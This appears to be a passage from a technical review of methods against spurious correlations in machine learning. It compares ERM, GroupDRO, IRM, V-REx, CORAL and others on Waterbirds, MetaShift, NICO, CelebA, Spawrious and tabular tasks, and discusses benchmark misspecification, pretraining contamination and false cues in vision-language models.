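Image generators can replace a background without a photo to paste in. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut the object out of each training image and generate four new backgrounds for it. For Waterbirds, two of these show water and two show land. By these counts, the share of birds on a matching background falls from 95% to 59%.

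They then train the network to produce similar features for the same bird on different backgrounds, a contrastive stage that needs no class labels. Finally, they fine-tune it with GroupDRO, which uses group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% with ERM to 92.5%, but most of that gain is available without generated images:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
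|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR | Validation only | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Generated images and GroupDRO | Training and validation | 89.6 | – | – |
| Full method | Training and validation | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

GroupDRO alone accounts for 20.8 points of the 21.7-point gain on Waterbirds. The remaining 0.9 is smaller than GroupDRO's standard deviation of 1.3, and the full method beats DFR by only 0.2. Without the contrastive stage, GroupDRO with generated images scored lower than GroupDRO alone. Yadav and colleagues didn't test the generated images without group labels, so we can't tell from their results how much the images would add to ERM.

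The images may help more when the test backgrounds are new. In MetaShift, the training pictures show cats on beds and sofas and dogs near benches and bikes, while the test pictures show both on shelves. GroupDRO can only reweight the backgrounds in the training data, and the full method beat it by 14.6 points. Two earlier methods that create new training images also reached about 78% on MetaShift, using group labels only for validation. On NICO++, the full method beat GroupDRO by 11.3 points but matched DFR.

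Even on MetaShift, the gain may not come entirely from the images. On Waterbirds, removing the brief ERM phase before GroupDRO lowered the full method's score to 87.7%, and using one learning rate for all layers lowered it to 85.8%. Both details mattered more than the contrastive stage. The validation images for MetaShift and NICO++ also come from the test contexts, so selection is closer to oracle selection than to training-domain validation.

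### When the assumed shift is wrong or incomplete

Removing a cue lowers accuracy if the expected shift doesn't happen. On digits whose colours still matched their labels as in training, the grey model would do clearly worse than one that used colour. The reward models lost much less accuracy, probably because the images contained most of the information in the text.

A second false cue that nobody has listed is a more serious problem. Converting the digits to grey would not remove the corner patch that Bae and colleagues added, so ERM could still learn to rely on it. Edits can also be incomplete. If a biography mentions a women's bar association, changing the names and pronouns leaves that clue to gender in place, and averaging over the copies won't remove the clue's influence.

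The cue may also be partly useful. If sex affects the risk of pneumonia in every hospital, making predictions independent of sex discards real information. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best predictor that ignores the cue does not generally have the lowest worst-case error across new domains, because the part of the input that the cue affects can also contain information useful in every domain. Their method can also discard too much when the useful features and the false one share a common cause.

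Some of these assumptions can be checked without labels from the new domain. Matton and colleagues test how far changing the cue moves the predictions, whether the weights nearly always favour the same value of the cue, and whether the model's text probabilities imply the same link between cue and label as its predictions do. If a test fails, they give the copies equal weight. These tests only cover cues the user already suspects. To find others, Makar and colleagues suggest tools that highlight the parts of an input a model relies on. Someone who knows the subject must then judge which of those parts are false cues.

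## Do invariance methods ever win on natural data?

IRM and V-REx have scored higher than standard training (ERM) on a few natural datasets, but the differences were within the error bars. The large gains on realistic images came from feature-matching methods such as CORAL, on generated photos of dogs whose backgrounds the designers controlled. Some researchers blame the benchmarks, because ignoring a false cue can help only if the cue is misleading at test time.

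### Two sets of real photos

In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues tested ERM and 15 specialized methods on Colored MNIST and two datasets of real photos, all with strong correlation shift. The photo datasets are NICO, which shows animals and vehicles in different contexts, and a modified version of CelebA. They followed DomainBed's search procedure, with oracle selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA and a separate validation domain for NICO. The table gives accuracies with standard errors.

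| Method | Main idea | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Lowest average loss | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 1.6 |
| IRM | One classifier that is best in every domain | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |
| V-REx | Equal risks | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | Lowest loss in the worst domain | 32.5 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |
| MMD | Matching feature distributions | 50.7 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 1.2 |
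| CORAL | Matching feature means and covariances | 30.0 ± 0.5 | 86.3 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 1.0 |
| DANN | Features that hide the domain | 24.5 ± 0.8 | 86.0 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 1.7 |
| ERDG | Entropy regularization | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 72.7 ± 1.9 |
| IGA | Similar gradients across domains | 29.7 ± 0.5 | 86.2 ± 0.7 | 71.0 ± 0.1 |
| ANDMask | Updates only where domains' gradients agree | 27.2 ± 1.4 | 86.2 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 0.8 |
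| RSC | Muting the features the network uses most | 28.6 ± 1.5 | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 74.3 ± 1.9 |
| SagNet | Ignoring image style | 30.5 ± 0.7 | 85.8 ± 1.4 | 69.8 ± 0.7 |
| Mixup | Blending images | 27.6 ± 1.8 | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 72.5 ± 1.5 |
| MLDG | Rehearsing a shift between training domains | 32.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 1.3 | 66.6 ± 2.4 |
| MTL | Giving the classifier a summary of the domain | 29.3 ± 0.1 | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 70.6 ± 0.8 |
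| ARM | Adapting to the test inputs | 34.6 ± 1.8 | 86.6 ± 0.7 | 67.3 ± 0.2 |

IRM beats ERM by 30 points on the coloured digits. On the photo datasets, it trails ERM by 1.8 points on CelebA and leads by 1.2 on NICO. V-REx beats ERM by 26 points on the digits, but leads by only 0.1 on CelebA and trails by 0.6 on NICO. Tuning without test data can't explain the CelebA results, because every method was tuned using test data there.

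The two photo datasets provide 30 comparisons between a specialized method and ERM. The specialized method leads by more than ERM's standard error in only one of them, RSC on NICO, and trails by more than that in 15. RSC's lead on NICO is 2.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. RSC also trails ERM on CelebA.

The NICO results are too noisy to rule out a true gain of two or three points, because the standard error of the difference between IRM and ERM is about 2.6 points. The V-REx result on CelebA is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.6 points, and makes a gain above 1.5 points unlikely.

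Group labels help on CelebA, but CORAL and MMD, which match feature statistics across domains, scored about a point below ERM in these runs. These results only partly fit the suggestion by Zhou and colleagues that both kinds of method should suit CelebA because its false cue is simple and shifts strongly.

Natural data can also contain correlation shift that nobody designed. Ye and colleagues found a noticeable amount between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photos meant to resemble the original. Their estimates seem reliable enough for this purpose, since they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 where their formula gives 0.8, on coloured digits with swap probabilities of 10% in training and 90% at test. They report that experiments on ImageNet-V2 also support their conclusion that current methods are still vulnerable to spurious correlations.

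Where diversity shift dominates, IRM and V-REx do no better than ERM. On four such datasets, IRM averaged 70.3% and V-REx 70.0%, against 70.5% for ERM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also reports that both performed poorly on the natural DomainBed datasets, even with oracle selection.

### Generated dogs on controlled backgrounds

The pictures in *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) are more realistic than coloured digits but aren't natural photos. Lynch and colleagues used an image generator to produce 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six kinds of background. They captioned the pictures with a second model and discarded those whose captions didn't mention a dog or other required content.

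In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background. In the hardest split, 97% of bulldog pictures in one training domain and 87% in the other show a jungle. The rest show a beach, which all four breeds share. Dachshunds usually appear in mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in desert. At test time, every bulldog is in the mountains, which the model has learned to associate with dachshunds, and the other breeds also switch to another breed's background.

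In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds share another. The pairs trade backgrounds at test. Each version has an easy, a medium and a hard split. These are average accuracies over the three splits, with models chosen by training-domain validation:

| Method | ResNet-18, one-to-one | ResNet-18, many-to-many | ResNet-50, one-to-one | ResNet-50, many-to-many |
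|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.2 | 57.0 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 53.4 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| GroupDRO | 67.2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 67.3 |
| CORAL | 76.7 | 64.8 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| CausIRL | 76.3 | 64.8 | 82.8 | 72.6 |
| MMD-AAE | 76.5 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 64.8 |

CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE all penalize differences between feature distributions. CORAL beat ERM in 11 of the 12 combinations of split and network, by an average of 7.7 points with the smaller network and 7.3 with the larger one. That is several times its usual gain on Office-Home. Lynch and colleagues print error bars of 0.00 to 0.09 beside these percentages. If these are fractions, as seems likely, most of the error bars are between 1 and 5 points and the largest is 9.

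IRM had no consistent effect. On the medium many-to-many split, it trailed ERM by 8.9 points with ResNet-18 and led by 14.8 with ResNet-50.

The background satisfies IRM's constraint, although Lynch and colleagues expected methods such as IRM to identify it as spurious from the change from 97% to 87%. In both domains of the hardest one-to-one split, every dog in the jungle is a bulldog, and a dog on the beach is equally likely to be any of the four breeds. Each background therefore predicts the same breeds in both domains, and only the share of beach pictures changes. V-REx, which Lynch and colleagues didn't test, could detect the difference, because a model that used only the background would misclassify three quarters of the beach pictures, giving error rates of about 2% in one domain and 10% in the other.

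In the many-to-many version, both penalties have even less signal to use, since the background identifies the pair of breeds perfectly in each training domain. In the hard split, the two domains show different backgrounds, so CORAL's penalty favors discarding background features. That can't fully explain CORAL's gains, because it still led by 6.7 and 12.1 points in the medium split, where both domains contain the same four backgrounds in equal numbers.

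Training-domain validation causes less trouble here than on the coloured digits. The labels are clean and the breed is visible in every picture, so a model can ignore the background without losing accuracy in training. All the methods scored 98–99% on familiar data.

The experiment favours the specialized methods in some ways. Lynch and colleagues chose the final splits partly by how ERM performed on them, and gave each specialized method ten extra tuning runs for its own hyperparameters. The ranking also depends on the network. MMD-AAE led ERM by 8.8 points on average with ResNet-18 but had no lead with ResNet-50.

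Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

### Medicine and text

A replicated win for IRM or V-REx in medicine or text is hard to find. Ye and colleagues measured 95.0 ± 0.4 for IRM, 94.1 ± 0.3 for V-REx and 94.7 ± 0.1 for ERM on Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images. ERDG, the best of the 15 methods they tested there, led by 0.8 points. IRM trailed ERM on this dataset in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Galstyan and colleagues.

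Zhu and colleagues point out that in text, the right label for the same sentence often depends on the domain. An invariance penalty that removes information about the domain can therefore do harm.

Robustness to wrong labels helped the penalties on coloured digits, but Qiao and Low also found no clear general benefit from it in experiments on real data.

### Could the benchmarks hide a win?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular datasets can't show whether a method has learned to ignore spurious features. As Stanford HAI explains, a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well in the new domain. A valid test needs a shift that makes the spurious feature harmful, so that a model that ignores it scores higher than one that uses it.

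An example with two cues shows how large the shift must be. Suppose a true cue and a false cue each average +1 for one class and −1 for the other in training, with independent bell-curve noise of variance 1. A model adds the true cue to $t$ times the false one and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. If the false cue's averages are $+m$ and $-m$ in the new domain, the model's accuracy there is

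$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+t\,m}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With equal class sizes, the accuracies are:

| Weight on the false cue | Training, $m=1$ | Slightly weaker cue, $m=0.8$ | Useless cue, $m=0$ | Reversed cue, $m=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0$ (invariant model) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| $t=0.5$ | 91.0 | 89.5 | 81.4 | 67.3 |
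| $t=1$ (ERM) | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

When the false cue is slightly weaker in the new domain, models with higher training accuracy are also more accurate there, a pattern called accuracy on the line. ERM loses 2.3 points in the new domain and the invariant model loses none, but ERM is still 5.7 points more accurate. Even a method that successfully removed the false cue would therefore score worse than ERM on this benchmark.

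The invariant model does better than ERM when the cue becomes useless or misleading. ERM falls behind only if $m$ drops below $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, so ignoring the false cue would still lower accuracy even if the cue lost half its strength.

The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and finds that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. It audits datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and finds that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. It recommends finding more by looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels. The team also applied its test to CivilComments and, according to Stanford HAI, found that spurious correlations are a concern there too, which fits the gains from group labels on that dataset.

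A benchmark can also fail as a test if the training data already show that the cue is unreliable. Salaudeen and Koyejo added another training domain to the coloured digits. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, accuracy on the reversed test domain remained far below accuracy on the others. When colour mostly disagreed with the label there, the gap narrowed greatly, and the standard deviation of accuracy across domains was below ten points.

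Even a dataset that shows accuracy on the line overall may contain groups of images on which models with higher training-domain accuracy do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues searched test sets for such groups and found that they sometimes made up more than half the test set. The images in these groups also had recognizable content in common, which matters because such a search can pick out difficult images that have nothing to do with a false cue.

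A benchmark could miss an advantage of IRM or V-REx for these reasons, but that isn't evidence that either would win on a better one. Most datasets may also lack harmful shifts because such shifts are rare. If false cues usually keep most of their predictive power in practice, it makes sense to use ERM, which relies on them. But when a rare reversal of a cue would be dangerous, as with an untreated collapsed lung, average performance on ordinary shifts is a poor measure of the risk.

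### Causal features in tabular data

Tabular data allows a more direct test because researchers can choose which variables to keep. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the target, trained some models on only those features and others on all available features, and tested them in another domain.

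Nastl and Hardt report that the models with all the features were more accurate on every task, both in the training domain and in the new one, and that accuracy dropped at least as much between domains for the causal models. They conclude that practitioners might as well train the best model they can on everything available.

Nastl and Hardt found that recent causal methods for domain generalization performed no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causal variables from data either failed to run or chose variables that did no better than the hand-picked ones. Their findings also held when they allowed for mistakes in deciding which variables were causal.

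Harmless shifts could explain why the full models were more accurate. In the example with two cues, a model that uses both is more accurate as long as the false cue remains predictive enough. But the invariant model in that example loses no accuracy, whereas the causal models lost as much as the full ones. So either the link between the causal features and the target must also have changed in the new domain, or the new domain must have contained more cases that are hard to predict.

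*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that, contrary to the theory's assumptions, the links between several causal features and the target changed across domains, while many non-causal features remained reliable. The paper criticizes Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether each feature was stable before including it. It argues that the experiments show the assumptions behind causal generalization failed on these datasets, not that stable causal features are useless.

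This is a fair objection to a general claim about causality, but it gives a practitioner little reason to discard features. Smoking can cause a disease without raising the risk equally in every population. Checking for stability requires data from several domains, and a feature that was stable in all of them can still change in the next one.

Medical researchers still often recommend causal selection. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two versions. One keeps the outcome's direct causes and effects, or its Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. The stricter version keeps only the causes. The review argues that a smaller model is less likely to include variables that differ between settings. This argument is theoretical, and on Nastl and Hardt's health tasks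 the models using all the variables did better.

### When pretraining has already covered the test domain

Pretraining can also hide a difference between methods. If a network has already learned from thousands of labelled sketches, ERM loses little accuracy when it moves from photos to sketches, so a penalty can't improve much on it. A specialized method can also gain simply by preserving more of the pretrained features, and that gain can be mistaken for generalization across the training domains.

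Yu and colleagues point out that the standard definition of domain generalization doesn't mention pretrained weights. Training from scratch would be the best way to avoid leakage from pretraining, but PACS and VLCS are too small for that. They therefore recommend networks pretrained without labels, which leak less information about the test domain and still allow a fairly accurate comparison. Ye and colleagues did train from scratch on NICO, because its animals and vehicles overlap heavily with the classes in ImageNet. Of their tests on natural photos, NICO is therefore the least affected by such leakage, but it is also the noisiest.

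Web-scale pretraining makes the problem worse. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers once designed test sets with styles strictly absent from ImageNet. Newer training sets cover so many styles that they may include the test domain. According to Sazdar and colleagues, their results show that the apparent success of large pretrained models on these tasks is often an illusion caused by this contamination.

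Contamination is more of a problem for comparing methods than for users. Someone who needs to classify sketches benefits from a model that has already seen millions of them. But its score on those sketches is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar scanner or a cue whose correlation with the label reverses, and a tie between IRM and ERM on such a benchmark doesn't show which would do better on a new domain.

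### False cues in vision-language models

Broad pretraining had not removed the problem by mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images. The study started with questions from existing benchmarks that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. It used people and a vision-language model to look for errors that a false cue might have caused, then checked the suspected cues with generated images.

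The resulting benchmark covers 124 kinds of false cue, each with one realistic question and ten generated ones, for a total of 1,364 questions. The best model answered only 37.1% correctly. The results show that models trained on enormous, varied datasets shared many of the same weaknesses. They don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use, because the team built the benchmark from cases that one strong model had already answered incorrectly.

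Fine-tuning on generated examples that emphasized false cues raised accuracy to 78.4%. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar cues, which suggests that the models learned to use the whole image instead of just avoiding particular shortcuts.

The fine-tuning worked without an invariance penalty but required examples in which the usual cues led the model to wrong predictions. The experiment therefore supports changing the training data, as targeted augmentation does. It doesn't show whether IRM or V-REx could have achieved the same result with the original images.
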